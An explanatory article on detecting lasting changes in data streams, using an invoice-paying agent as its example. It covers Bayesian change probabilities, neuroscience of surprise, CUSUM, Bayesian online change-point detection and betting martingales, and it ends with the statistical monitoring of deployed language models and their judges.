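Confidence makes an agent learn less from ordinary observations, because the second term shrinks, but it can make the agent learn more from extreme ones. A confident agent makes narrower predictions, so an extreme observation fits them worse and the change probability goes up. For two agents that have seen 10 and 1,000 invoices with a scatter of $100, an invoice for $1,050 moves the first agent's estimate by about $5 and the second's by about 6 cents. An invoice for $1,400 moves the first by $137 and the second by $171. (The first agent's change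 probability is about 0.28 here, because its uncertainty about the average adds to the $100 scatter and widens its prediction.) Under standard Bayesian updating, a confident agent would nearly ignore the $1,400 invoice, and allowing for change points prevents this.

Heilbron and Meyniel tested for this kind of reasoning with 23 people, who watched or listened to long sequences of two stimuli, A and B. Two hidden probabilities controlled each sequence: the chance that an A would follow an A, and the chance that a B would follow a B. These probabilities had unrelated values but always changed at the same moment, and participants knew this. Participants were occasionally asked to estimate the next stimulus and rate their confidence.

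Suppose a long run of As appears when repeated As had been rare. A flat learner revises only its estimate for A. A learner that reasons about change points infers that both probabilities have probably changed, so it also loses confidence in its estimate for B, even without new evidence about B. People's confidence followed the second pattern.

This could help the invoice agent catch changed bank accounts, which it otherwise misses. Suppose its designer builds in the assumption that a supplier's price, billing schedule and account details often change together, for instance when another company buys the supplier. A strange amount would then make the agent less sure of the account number too, and it could ask the clerk to check both. This works only for links that the designer built into the model or that the agent learned from experience.

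### Where people fall short of the ideal

People follow these rules only roughly. In the experiment by Heilbron and Meyniel, participants' estimates correlated with the ideal learner's at 0.56, but their confidence at only 0.19. In an earlier study with similar sequences, *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* (Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene, 2015), 18 people had to report every change they noticed. Their rate of correct reports was only 23 percentage points higher than their rate of false ones. Some of the mistakes were reasonable, since false reports tended to come when a change was likely according to the ideal learner. Participants also correctly grew more confident as a stable period went on and were less confident when a change seemed likely.

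Some errors go consistently in one direction. According to *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, people tend to assume that the world changes abruptly even when it is stable, which makes them learn too much from noise. *Functionally Dissociable Influences on Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* separates the effects of surprise and uncertainty on learning from that of reward, which affected people's updating when it should not have. *Age differences in learning emerge from an insufficient representation of uncertainty* traces differences between older and younger adults to the uncertainty term in the rule. Behavior can also fail to follow confidence, as in the study of compulsivity. This matters to engineers because an agent that computes its confidence correctly is no safer if nothing connects that confidence to its actions.

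A program can apply the formulas without these biases, but it will make consistent errors of its own if its assumptions are wrong, for example if it uses the wrong change probability or expects outliers when prices really change.

### The period after a change

The rules also show how uncertain the agent should be after it sees the $1,400 invoice. The table gives the results for an agent whose relative uncertainty was 0.1 beforehand.

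| After the $1,400 invoice | If rare events are changes | If rare events are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare event | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Learning rate | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| New estimate | $1,195 | $1,023 |
| New relative uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Next amounts within 3 standard deviations | $560 to $1,830 | $720 to $1,330 |

If the price can change, relative uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.8 because the agent no longer knows whether the old price or a new one applies. Its estimate of $1,195 lies between the two, and the agent itself believes the supplier almost certainly doesn't charge that amount.

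An alarm that relies only on surprise is dangerous at this point, because the surprise score returns to normal well before the agent has learned the new price. Suppose the price has really risen to $1,300 and the next invoice is for that amount. The agent's prediction is now so wide that the invoice scores only about 0.5 standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the agent would pay it without asking, and it would also pay a bill for $1,800.

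Relative uncertainty recovers more slowly. If the next invoices are ordinary ones at the new price, it falls from 0.80 to 0.44, then 0.31, then 0.24, and takes about nine invoices to return to 0.1. Recovery takes longer if each observation carries less information. Behrens and colleagues describe an ideal learner that was sure, after 120 stable trials, that blue had a 75 percent chance. Fifteen trials after the chance dropped to 20 percent, the learner still gave substantial probability to both the old state and a new one. It took another 25 trials to become confident again.

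An agent should therefore also defer when it is highly uncertain about its own estimate, even if nothing surprising has just happened. If the owner set the limit at a relative uncertainty of 0.3, the agent would send the clerk the $1,400 invoice because of its surprise score and the next three because of uncertainty. If surprising invoices were only outliers, the agent would ask about the $1,400 invoice and then carry on as before.

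Asking is also unusually informative during this period. Before the $1,400 invoice arrived, the agent was 99 percent sure that the price hadn't just changed, so an answer from the clerk would have removed about 0.08 bits of uncertainty on average. With the probabilities now at 57 and 43 percent, the same answer would remove 0.99 bits on average, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question.

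How much the agent learns also depends on what it asks. If the clerk only approves the payment, the agent learns little about later invoices, because the clerk might approve it whether it reflects a rush order or a new price. If the clerk confirms that the price has changed, the agent can discard the old invoices, but it has only one invoice to go on and its relative uncertainty is still 0.5. If the clerk tells it the new price, the agent can go back to work at once.

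## How the brain signals surprise

The rules for learning distinguish ordinary scatter from evidence of a new price. In 2005, the neuroscientists Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain makes the same distinction using two chemicals. In their model, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the randomness an animal already allows for. Noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, evidence that the animal's model of its environment no longer holds.

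### When to abandon a context

A guessing game shows how the model works. Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány (2023), in *How uncertain are you?*, had people play against a cartoon figure that hid a stone in one of its hands on every turn. The figure favored one hand, and from time to time it switched its favorite without warning. According to the model, a player's brain would go through these steps:

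1. It settles on a context, such as "the figure favors its left hand".
2. It learns how reliable the context is. If the stone is in the left hand only 65 percent of the time, the other 35 percent is expected uncertainty, and acetylcholine reports it.
3. After each guess, it works out how probable it is that the favorite has switched. Noradrenaline reports this probability.
4. It weighs the two signals. If the acetylcholine level already accounts for the wrong guesses, the context stays in place. If noradrenaline rises far enough relative to acetylcholine, the brain abandons the context and starts learning a new one.

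This takes more evidence in a noisier environment. Suppose a player was sure that the figure favored its left hand, and knows that the favorite switches on 6 percent of turns. If the figure uses its favorite hand 85 percent of the time, the probability of a switch under Bayes' rule is 27 percent after one wrong guess and 70 percent after a second. If the figure uses it only 65 percent of the time, the player needs four wrong guesses in a row before a switch becomes more likely than not. In the invoice example, the 43 percent probability of a price change after a $1,400 bill falls to about 0.2 percent if amounts scatter by $400 instead of $100.

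Acetylcholine and noradrenaline also affect attention. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* explains that, in the model, an animal with vague expectations should rely more on its senses. *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* notes that both chemicals strengthen incoming sensory signals relative to signals from within the cortex. In the model, only noradrenaline can also make the animal treat the old context as over.

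Few studies have directly tested this division of labor. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* describes one that used drugs to alter several brain chemicals. The study broadly linked acetylcholine to unreliable cues and noradrenaline to learning from unexpected change.

### Evidence from the pupil

Most experiments on people measure noradrenaline release indirectly, by the width of the pupil. In animals, the pupil widens shortly after a burst of activity in the locus coeruleus. But acetylcholine, serotonin and other chemicals also affect the pupil, so a wider pupil doesn't prove that the brain has released noradrenaline.

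Pajkossy and colleagues measured pupils to separate two meanings of "unexpected uncertainty": the probability that something has changed, and the resulting doubt about what is now true. In many tasks these rise together. In the stone game, doubt is greatest when the probability of a switch is 50 percent and falls as the probability rises further, because a player who is 95 percent sure that the favorite has switched knows which hand to pick.

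Twenty-six people played a version in which the figure used its favorite hand 75 percent of the time, and 37 others played both an 85 percent and a 65 percent version. The researchers estimated each player's beliefs with a Bayesian model fitted to that player's guesses. Pupils widened more when a switch was more probable and, separately, when the player was more uncertain.

In the 65 percent game, these effects appeared only from about two seconds after the result. A real switch in that game made no detectable difference to how often players changed hands or how much their pupils widened. This fits Yu and Dayan's model, in which changes should be harder to detect when people know that results are highly random. In the 85 percent game, players did change hands more often after a switch, but their pupils showed no detectable difference, so people can notice and act on changes that don't show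 up in pupil size.

### Rival accounts of noradrenaline

Noradrenaline has a somewhat different role in other theories. Also in 2005, Bouret and Sara proposed the network reset hypothesis, in which strong violations of expectation trigger the locus coeruleus to break up the current pattern of brain activity. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* describes this as clearing the way for the brain to adapt. In a closely related idea, noradrenaline is an interrupt signal that suspends processing based on old expectations so that new evidence counts for more. Neither idea includes much detail about what should replace the old pattern.

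Adaptive gain theory concerns gain, which is how strongly neurons respond to their inputs. Locus coeruleus cells fire steadily in the background and also in brief bursts. *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning* (O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues, 2025) explains how the balance between the two could affect behavior. Moderate background firing with bursts keeps an animal responding selectively to a task that is still rewarding. Higher background firing makes it less selective, so it tries other options. In this account, the balance depends on whether a behavior is still useful, which is not the same as whether a prediction failed.

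Li and colleagues favor a third account, the latent-state transition theory. A latent state is a hidden cause of what a person observes. In their example, a diner gets a bad meal at a familiar restaurant because the usual chef is out sick. If the diner concludes that a different chef cooked the meal, they don't blame the usual one. In this theory, noradrenaline signals the switch to a new inferred state, whether that state lasts for one meal or for years.

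The accounts overlap but lead to different predictions. If noradrenaline mainly controls gain, altering noradrenaline should change how consistently people choose. If it signals unexpected uncertainty, altering it should matter most after the environment changes. If it signals switches between hidden states, it should also signal the return to an old state, even though nothing surprising happens at that moment.

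### Broken patterns and emerging patterns

A detector of failed predictions should also respond to some changes and not others. Zhao, Chait, Dayan and colleagues (2019), in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, tested this with sequences of 20 tones a second. Some sequences began as a repeating pattern of ten tones and then became random, while others did the reverse. Participants were listening for short silent gaps, so the changes were irrelevant to their task. Earlier recordings had shown that the brain detects both kinds of change at about the same speed, even when people attend to something else.

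In groups of 18 and 14 people, pupils widened within about a second when a pattern of tones changed to random tones, but not when a pattern emerged. Pupils also widened in another 18 people when the random tones were the same ten used in the pattern, so unfamiliar tones were not the cause.

The asymmetry has two exceptions. When the researchers asked 28 other people to report the changes, pupils also widened for emerging patterns. Pupils also widened strongly, without that instruction, when a random sequence turned into a single repeated tone. A two-tone pattern produced a weaker response, and patterns of five or ten tones produced none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the brain treats the start of a complex pattern as a gradual change, which it can learn without discarding its current model.

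In a random sequence every tone is equally likely, so the first tones of a new pattern don't violate any expectation. The invoice agent can miss a new pattern in the same way. If a supplier's bills normally vary by $100 around $1,000 and then all come to exactly $1,000, each one has a surprise score of zero, although something about the supplier has clearly changed.

Even a broken pattern does not always produce a response. In *Tonal Surprisal and Contextual Shifts Evoke Distinct Pupil Dilation*, van Haren, Schröder and colleagues (2026) had 28 people listen passively to slower sequences that moved between predictable and unpredictable stretches. Improbable tones widened the pupils for up to 2.8 seconds. But in the 22 people with enough usable data, a shift from a predictable stretch to an unpredictable one had no significant effect of its own, while a shift between two different predictable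 stretches had a modest one.

The likely reason for the difference is that even the predictable stretches were partly random. About one tone in ten came from a different range, so a single odd tone couldn't show that the stretch was over. In the exact patterns that Zhao and colleagues used, one wrong tone was enough to show that the pattern had ended.

### What happens when researchers alter noradrenaline

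Pupil studies show that a signal accompanies learning, but not that it causes learning. Drug studies test causation more directly. Jepma and colleagues had participants do the missile task twice, a week apart, once after 40 milligrams of atomoxetine and once after a placebo. Atomoxetine slows the reabsorption of noradrenaline, which leaves more of it between cells. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was which.

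On average, the drug did not change learning rates in the 30 people whose data the researchers analyzed. After change points, however, it raised learning rates in people with low rates on the placebo and lowered them in people with high ones.

Chance can produce this pattern, because someone with an unusually low score in one session tends to score closer to the average in the other. To see how much of the effect this explained, Jepma and colleagues randomly swapped the "drug" and "placebo" labels 100,000 times. The shuffled data gave a stronger effect than the real data 7 percent of the time after obvious changes, 4 percent of the time after subtle ones, and 42 percent of the time on trials without a change.

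This evidence is only suggestive. The drug's effect appeared after changes, as Yu and Dayan's model predicts, and it fits the common view that noradrenaline works best at a middle level. But atomoxetine also raises dopamine in the cortex, so noradrenaline may not be the only cause.

O'Callaghan and colleagues found an effect closer to adaptive gain. They gave atomoxetine and a placebo to 19 people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the locus coeruleus early. Participants learned by trial and error which symbols tended to win or lose 50 pence. They avoided the losing symbol 67 percent of the time on the drug and 57 percent on the placebo. The drug had no clear effect on their learning rate, but it seemed to make them act more consistently on what they had learned, most clearly when choosing between symbols that could win money.

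The odds in that task never changed, so it could not test how noradrenaline affects the response to a change. But atomoxetine increased both the resting size of the pupil and its response to feedback, which is a problem for how researchers often interpret pupil size. They take the resting size as a sign of background firing and the response to events as a sign of bursts, and they expect bursts to be weak when background firing is strong.

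Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025), in *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, infused clonidine, a drug that suppresses noradrenaline cells, directly into the locus coeruleus of rats. The rats had already learned to press a lever for food when they saw a light or heard a sound. In one experiment, the researchers presented a light and a sound together but gave only one pellet, less than the two signals had led the rats to expect. Nine rats that received salt water instead of the drug later pressed less for that sound than for one that had always been played alone. Nine rats that received clonidine responded equally to both sounds, as if they had learned nothing from the smaller reward.

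In another experiment, the food stopped altogether. Four weeks later the two groups responded about equally, but when food became available again, the clonidine rats went back to pressing sooner. This suggests they had learned less from the food's absence.

These results show that the locus coeruleus contributes to learning from disappointing outcomes, although the groups were small and the difference between the two sounds disappeared by the fourth test trial. The same laboratory had earlier suppressed the locus coeruleus with light and found no effect on this kind of learning. Brink and colleagues point out that the earlier technique reached only about 55 percent of the cells.

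### One-off events and lasting changes

Li and colleagues compared outliers with lasting changes, which neither the drug studies nor the tone experiments did. They made the comparison in the experiment where people predicted colors and reproduced them from memory. Each person did one block of 120 trials with lasting changes in the average color and another 120 with outliers and a slowly drifting average. Every trial showed two colored patches for a fifth of a second, and each patch had a 15 percent chance of starting a lasting change or being an outlier, depending on the block.

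The researchers recorded pupils and also brain waves from the scalp. They were interested in the P300, a wave that follows surprising events. Its early part, called the P3a, is strongest toward the front of the head, and its later part, the P3b, is strongest further back. They had registered five predictions in advance:

1. Pupils and the P300 respond more strongly to colors that probably mark a new state, in both blocks.
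2. When the response is stronger, expectations distort the remembered color less.
3. A stronger response goes with more learning in the block with lasting changes and less learning in the block with outliers.
4. After an outlier, the pupil widens a second time as the brain returns to the old state.
5. People whose responses are closely tied to the reduced distortion also have responses that are closely tied to learning.

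The results supported all five. The pupil response came 1.5 to 4 seconds after a surprising color, and the P3a came after about 0.45 seconds. The P3b did not respond more strongly to surprising colors. This was unexpected because Jepma and colleagues had found that a P300 measured toward the back of the head predicted learning rates. Li and colleagues suggest that the P3b reflects updates to working memory, which their task required on every trial, surprising or not.

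The first response did not distinguish a one-off event from a lasting change. A strong response went with more learning in one block and less in the other, so participants also had to know which block they were in to determine how much to learn. Some people learned in much the same way in both blocks, and for them the relationship between the response and learning did not reverse.

Only the second dilation distinguished outliers from other events. It suggests that the brain sets the old state aside after an odd event and then returns to it, instead of ignoring the event. Simpler theories of surprise don't predict this result, but it is the weakest of the five. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and it came later than Li and colleagues had expected, after participants had made their next prediction. They attribute the delay to the pupil responding slowly. Effort is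 another possible explanation, since after an outlier people have to recall the earlier colors to predict the next one.

### Different signals from one small nucleus

All these theories treat noradrenaline more or less as a single message to the whole brain. The anatomy seemed to support this, because the locus coeruleus is tiny but its fibers reach most of the nervous system. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) showed that in mice the noradrenaline neurons there differ in where they lie, where they send their fibers and what they respond to.

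Researchers traced 132 cells in full. Some had more than 70 centimeters of fiber, but most cells sent most of their fiber to one part of the nervous system. Cells near the top of the nucleus mainly reached the front of the brain, including the cortex, and cells near the bottom mainly reached the hindbrain and spinal cord. The activity of many genes also shifted gradually from top to bottom, with no sharp line between cell types.

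The researchers then recorded 241 cells in 19 mice that chose between licking a left and a right tube for water. The chance of water from each tube changed from time to time, so the mice had to keep learning. Nearly every cell fired more after the cue to choose, but other responses varied:

| | Cells nearer the top | Cells nearer the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Cortex and other forebrain areas | Hindbrain and spinal cord |
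| Before the cue | Weaker link to ignoring it | More active if the mouse went on to ignore it |
| At the choice | More active when the mouse switched sides | More active when it stayed with the same side |
| At the outcome | More often excited by a reward | More often excited by a missing reward |

Signals reaching the frontal cortex followed reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the mouse received and the reward it expected. This differs from surprise because an unexpected reward makes the error positive and an unexpected disappointment makes it negative, though both may be equally surprising. Some of the other cells responded to a missing reward regardless of how much the mouse had expected it, so their responses did not measure surprise either.

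Su and colleagues' results make a single brain-wide surprise signal unlikely, at least in mice. They also make pupil size harder to interpret, because a single measurement can't show which cells were active. They may help explain why drug studies have conflicting results, since a drug that affects the whole nucleus alters several signals at once.

But position explained only about 15 to 17 percent of the differences between cells in their activity before ignored cues and during switches, and nearly all the cells responded to the cue, which suggests that they share some signals. The experiment also didn't compare lasting changes with outliers. Noradrenaline could still signal unexpected uncertainty in the cortex while serving other functions elsewhere.

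### What carries over to machines

Yu and Dayan's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty is useful to engineers even if their account of the brain chemistry is wrong. An agent can estimate both how noisy a supplier's invoices are and how probable it is that the supplier has changed. The noisier the invoices, the more evidence the agent should need before it concludes that the supplier has changed. The stone game is a reason to be careful about using the probability of change to decide when to ask for help, because an agent that is almost sure a supplier has moved to a known new price has little left to ask about.

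The second dilation, if it holds up, suggests that when something odd happens, an agent should keep its old model instead of overwriting it. The invoice agent could then go back to the old price as soon as the clerk explains that the $1,400 bill was a rush order.

The findings in mice suggest giving an agent several surprise scores rather than one. The agent could score amounts, bank details and billing dates separately and send each score to the part of the program that uses it. A strange bank account would then stand out even on a bill for exactly $1,000. But this is an analogy, and the mouse experiment doesn't show that several scores work better in software.

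The biggest gap is about deference itself, because none of these studies let people or animals pass a decision to someone else. The closest case is the mice that ignored the cue, but they gave up a chance of water rather than asking for help. How likely they were to ignore it also depended on their recent rewards, which looks more like a loss of interest than caution.

Other experiments have directly tested opting out and asking for help. Robert Hampton reported in 2001 that rhesus monkeys did better on memory tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline. In 2016, Louise Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Sid Kouider reported a similar ability in 20-month-old children, who had to remember where a toy was hidden. Children who could turn to a parent for help did so selectively, and they made fewer mistakes than children who could not. Together, the experiments show that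 animals and young children can act on uncertainty about their own memory. They don't show that a surprise signal causes this behavior, because the uncertainty was not about a failed prediction and neither experiment measured noradrenaline.

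## Detecting a lasting change in a stream of data

Suppose the supplier raises its average price from $1,000 to $1,100 and the standard deviation stays at $100. A typical invoice is now one standard deviation above the old average, which is unremarkable for a single invoice. If the alarm threshold is 3 standard deviations from the old average, the agent defers only on amounts above $1,300 or below $700, and about 1 invoice in 44 falls outside that range at the new price. On average, the agent pays 43 bills at the new price before it asks for help. If the price rises by only $50, it pays about 154.

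Evidence of a change builds up much sooner. If the price were still $1,000, the average of 20 invoices in a row would reach $1,100 only about once in 250,000 tries. The agent misses this evidence because it scores each invoice separately.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of small deviations. Factory inspectors still use his method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. After each observation, the agent updates a total S, which starts at zero:

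S = max(0, S + z − k)

Here z is how far the invoice is above the predicted mean, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the agent subtracts for each invoice. The agent raises the alarm when S passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5, S tends to fall by 0.5 per invoice at the old price (until it reaches zero) and to rise by 0.5 per invoice at a price of $1,100.

In the following list, the supplier raises its price just before invoice 4, and h is 5.

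| Invoice | Amount | z | z − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,020 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | $930 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | $1,080 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | $1,130 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | $1,060 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | $1,190 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | $980 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | $1,110 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | $1,210 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | $1,040 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| 11 | $1,120 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
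| 12 | $1,090 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

The alarm sounds at invoice 12, the ninth at the new price, although no invoice was more than 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. The agent can also tell the clerk that the change probably came soon after invoice 2, when S was last zero, and that the ten invoices since then average $1,101.

The floor at zero lets the alarm respond quickly to a change. Without it, 1,000 ordinary invoices would lower the total to about −500, and the total would then take about 1,000 invoices at the new price to return to zero.

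The allowance k comes from comparing two explanations. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, z − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of the invoice's probability if the average is $1,100 divided by its probability if the average is still $1,000. This ratio is a Bayes Factor surprise whose reset prior allows only one new price. Adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios, so at S = 5.1 the invoices since number 3 are about 164 times as probable under the higher price as under the old one.

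To detect a shift of another size, the owner should set k to half that shift. According to the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), this gives the shortest delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms.

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of observations before an alarm. The CUSUM in this comparison keeps two totals, one for rises and one for falls.

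| Change in average price | Single threshold of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| $50 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| $100 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| $200 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a $100 rise four times as fast as the single threshold, with fewer false alarms. The single threshold detects a $300 rise slightly faster, and it can stop an extreme invoice before the agent pays it. The chapter notes that inspectors often run both charts at once, and the invoice agent should do the same.

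The moving average in the last column is the learning rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.2. It works well as an alarm if the agent compares it with the original $1,000.

### False alarms and delay

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait after a real change. The software company SAS publishes tables of both. For a CUSUM that watches only for rises, with k = 0.5, they give:

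| Threshold h | Average invoices between false alarms | Average invoices to detect a $100 rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

With 1,000 invoices a month and a threshold of 5, the agent sends the clerk about one false alarm a month. If it also watches for falls, false alarms come twice as often, once every 465 invoices.

Each extra point on the threshold makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and costs only two more invoices of delay. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed why the exchange is so favorable. He fixed the shortest acceptable average time between false alarms and looked for the alarm with the smallest delay in the worst case, taken over every moment when the change might come and every history that might precede it. As false alarms become rare, the best achievable delay is close to:

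delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / D(new distribution‖old distribution)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0.5 nats for a shift of one standard deviation. Making false alarms e (about 2.7) times as rare therefore takes 1 / 0.5 = 2 extra observations, which matches the tables. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that no method does better by Lorden's criterion, even when false alarms are not rare.

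Both proofs assume that the owner knows the old and new distributions exactly and that the observations are independent. An agent that estimates the old average from 16 past invoices could easily be off by $25. According to the tables, if the true average is $25 higher than the estimate, the agent raises a false alarm after about 142 invoices instead of 931. Choosing the wrong k does less harm. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the CUSUM detects a $50 rise in 29 invoices instead of 38 and a $100 rise in 11.4 instead of 10.4, but it raises false alarms somewhat more often, once in 737 invoices.

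### Bayesian online change-point detection

A CUSUM needs a guess about the size of the change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces that guess with a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. After 12 invoices, for example, the agent might give a 60 percent probability to a run of 12 and spread the remaining 40 percent over shorter runs.

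It also needs a hazard rate H, the probability that a run ends now, given how long it has lasted. If changes are equally likely at any time and come once in 250 observations on average, H is always 1/250. If a supplier reviews its prices every January, the hazard rate for a price change would jump once a year.

With a constant hazard rate, each new invoice y leads to four steps:

1. For every possible run length r, the agent computes p(y | last r invoices), the probability of the new invoice judging only by the last r.
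2. It computes the weight for that run having continued: old probability of r × (1 − H) × p(y | last r invoices).
3. It computes the weight for a new run that starts with this invoice: H × p₀(y), where p₀ is again the probability under the reset prior.
4. It divides every weight by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The agent then predicts the next invoice by averaging the predictions from all run lengths, weighting each by the probability of its run length. This is the exact form of the surprise-weighted learning that Liakoni and colleagues describe. After the $1,400 invoice, the probability of a run of one is the agent's gamma weight, 43 percent.

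Adams and MacKay place the possible change after the newest observation rather than before it. In their version, if the hazard rate H is constant, the probability of a run length of zero always equals H, no matter how strange the data are. An alarm based on their version therefore has to use the total probability of short runs instead.

Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below 1 in 10,000. This stops the list from growing without end and keeps the average computation per step constant.

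"Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection" tests the method on measurements from drilling a well, where the average jumped; daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, where the scatter changed; and British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, where the accident rate changed. In the drilling data, the most probable run length (the time since the last change) dropped to zero where the average visibly jumped. These demonstrations show that the method can follow different kinds of change, but they don't include a count of false alarms or missed changes. A version that also tracks scatter could detect that a supplier's bills all suddenly come to exactly $1,000, while a CUSUM on the amounts would stay at zero.

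The method's sensitivity depends on its reset prior. Suppose an agent sees the 12 invoices above, uses a hazard rate of 0.01 and already knows the old average precisely. If its prior allows a new price to be anything from $0 to $10,000, the agent assigns only a 5 percent probability to the price having changed. That is lower than the 11 percent it would have assigned before seeing the invoices, because a new price drawn from such a wide range would rarely land so close to the old one. If the prior instead sets any new price at $1,100, the probability is about 85 percent. A vague reset prior is suited to detecting large jumps, but an owner who cares about small increases has to build them into the prior.

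### Betting that something has changed

Another family of tests uses a betting game instead of probabilities of change. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each invoice arrives, that the supplier's price has gone up. Each dollar staked pays back e^(z − 0.5) dollars, so an invoice for $1,200 returns $4.48 and one for $1,000 returns 61 cents. If invoices still follow the old bell curve, each dollar staked returns exactly $1 on average, so the gambler can't expect to profit unless the distribution has changed.

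On the invoices above, a gambler who always bets everything has $24.50 after invoice 11. The agent raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α dollars, where α is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5 percent, the threshold is $20, so the agent raises the alarm at invoice 11.

This threshold relies on Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with $1 in a fair game and stop if they reach $20. Together they can't expect to end up with more than their original $1,000, so on average at most 50 of them can ever reach $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent over the whole life of the test, however often anyone checks it. An ordinary statistical test at the 5 percent level has that chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, so the overall chance grows with repeated checks.

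Statisticians call the wealth in a fair game of this kind a test martingale. An e-process is any nonnegative running score that never exceeds the wealth in such a game, so the same threshold works for it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to the steps within a single agent run. It shows that wealth grows fastest on average, on a logarithmic scale, when the bet is the ratio of the two probabilities, as it is in the invoice example.

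Changes that come late take longer to detect. After 1,000 ordinary invoices, a gambler who kept making this bet would have almost nothing left, and even after a large price rise would need hundreds of invoices to win the money back. One remedy is to start a new gambler with $1 at every invoice. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways to combine the gamblers. Taking the wealth of the richest one gives a CUSUM. After invoice 12, that is the gambler who started at invoice 3 and now has $164, the same figure as before. Adding up all the gamblers' wealth, which comes to $533, gives a method called Shiryaev-Roberts.

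With new money coming in at every step, someone will eventually get lucky, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer small. Raising the alarm at a wealth of 1/α now guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. This bound can be very conservative. The CUSUM threshold of 5 corresponds to a wealth of $148, which guarantees an average of at least 148 invoices before a false alarm, but the tables give 931.

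Conformal test martingales don't assume a bell curve. The agent ranks each new surprise score among earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is low for an unusually surprising invoice. If nothing has changed, all p-values are equally likely. The gambler bets against that, for example by taking a bet that pays 1.5 − p dollars per dollar staked. This bet pays $1 on average when p-values are evenly spread and more when low ones become common.

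All these guarantees depend on three conditions. The gambler must choose each bet before seeing the observation and must never be able to lose more than the stake. The third condition is harder to meet. As long as nothing has changed, the bet must return no more than $1 per dollar on average, given everything that came before. If the old average was really $1,025, the invoice bet would return $1.28 on average and the 5 percent limit would fail. Conformal bets instead require exchangeability, which means every ordering of the data is equally probable. A supplier that always bills more in December violates this, so the agent could raise a false alarm that month.

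### Watching deployed language models

The same methods apply to a whole deployment, where the stream is thousands of answers or agent runs. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, an invited discussion rather than an experiment, Xie (2026) argues that operators should monitor a deployed language model much as a factory monitors a production line. They would record each prompt, response and piece of feedback, score each record for something like accuracy or refusals, and run a change detector on the scores. The detector would check for changes in the system's behavior rather than judge individual answers.

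Xie also warns that exchangeability is hard to justify here. Users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, tool results feed into later prompts, and providers update models. An operator wants to know about some of these changes, but others are part of normal use.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested what happens when operators ignore the problem of repeated checking. Many companies use a second language model, called a judge, to score their product's answers, and investigate if the scores fall. But the judge's provider may update it without notice, so a lower score could mean a worse product or a stricter judge.

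Li's solution uses 200 items that people rated before monitoring began. After every five ordinary items, the current judge scores one of these 200 again, picked at random. The product doesn't affect these scores, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge has changed.

Li then compared three alarms on that gap, using ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. Each test covered 60 streams of 1,200 items, and any change came after item 300. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares recent scores with the original average at the 5 percent level. Page-Hinkley is closely related to CUSUM. The real change was a switch from one Gemini model to another, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

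| | Rolling z-test | Page-Hinkley | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, assistant answers | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| False alarms, summaries | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Change detected, assistant answers | 73% | 8% | 97% |
| Change detected, summaries | 83% | 40% | 83% |

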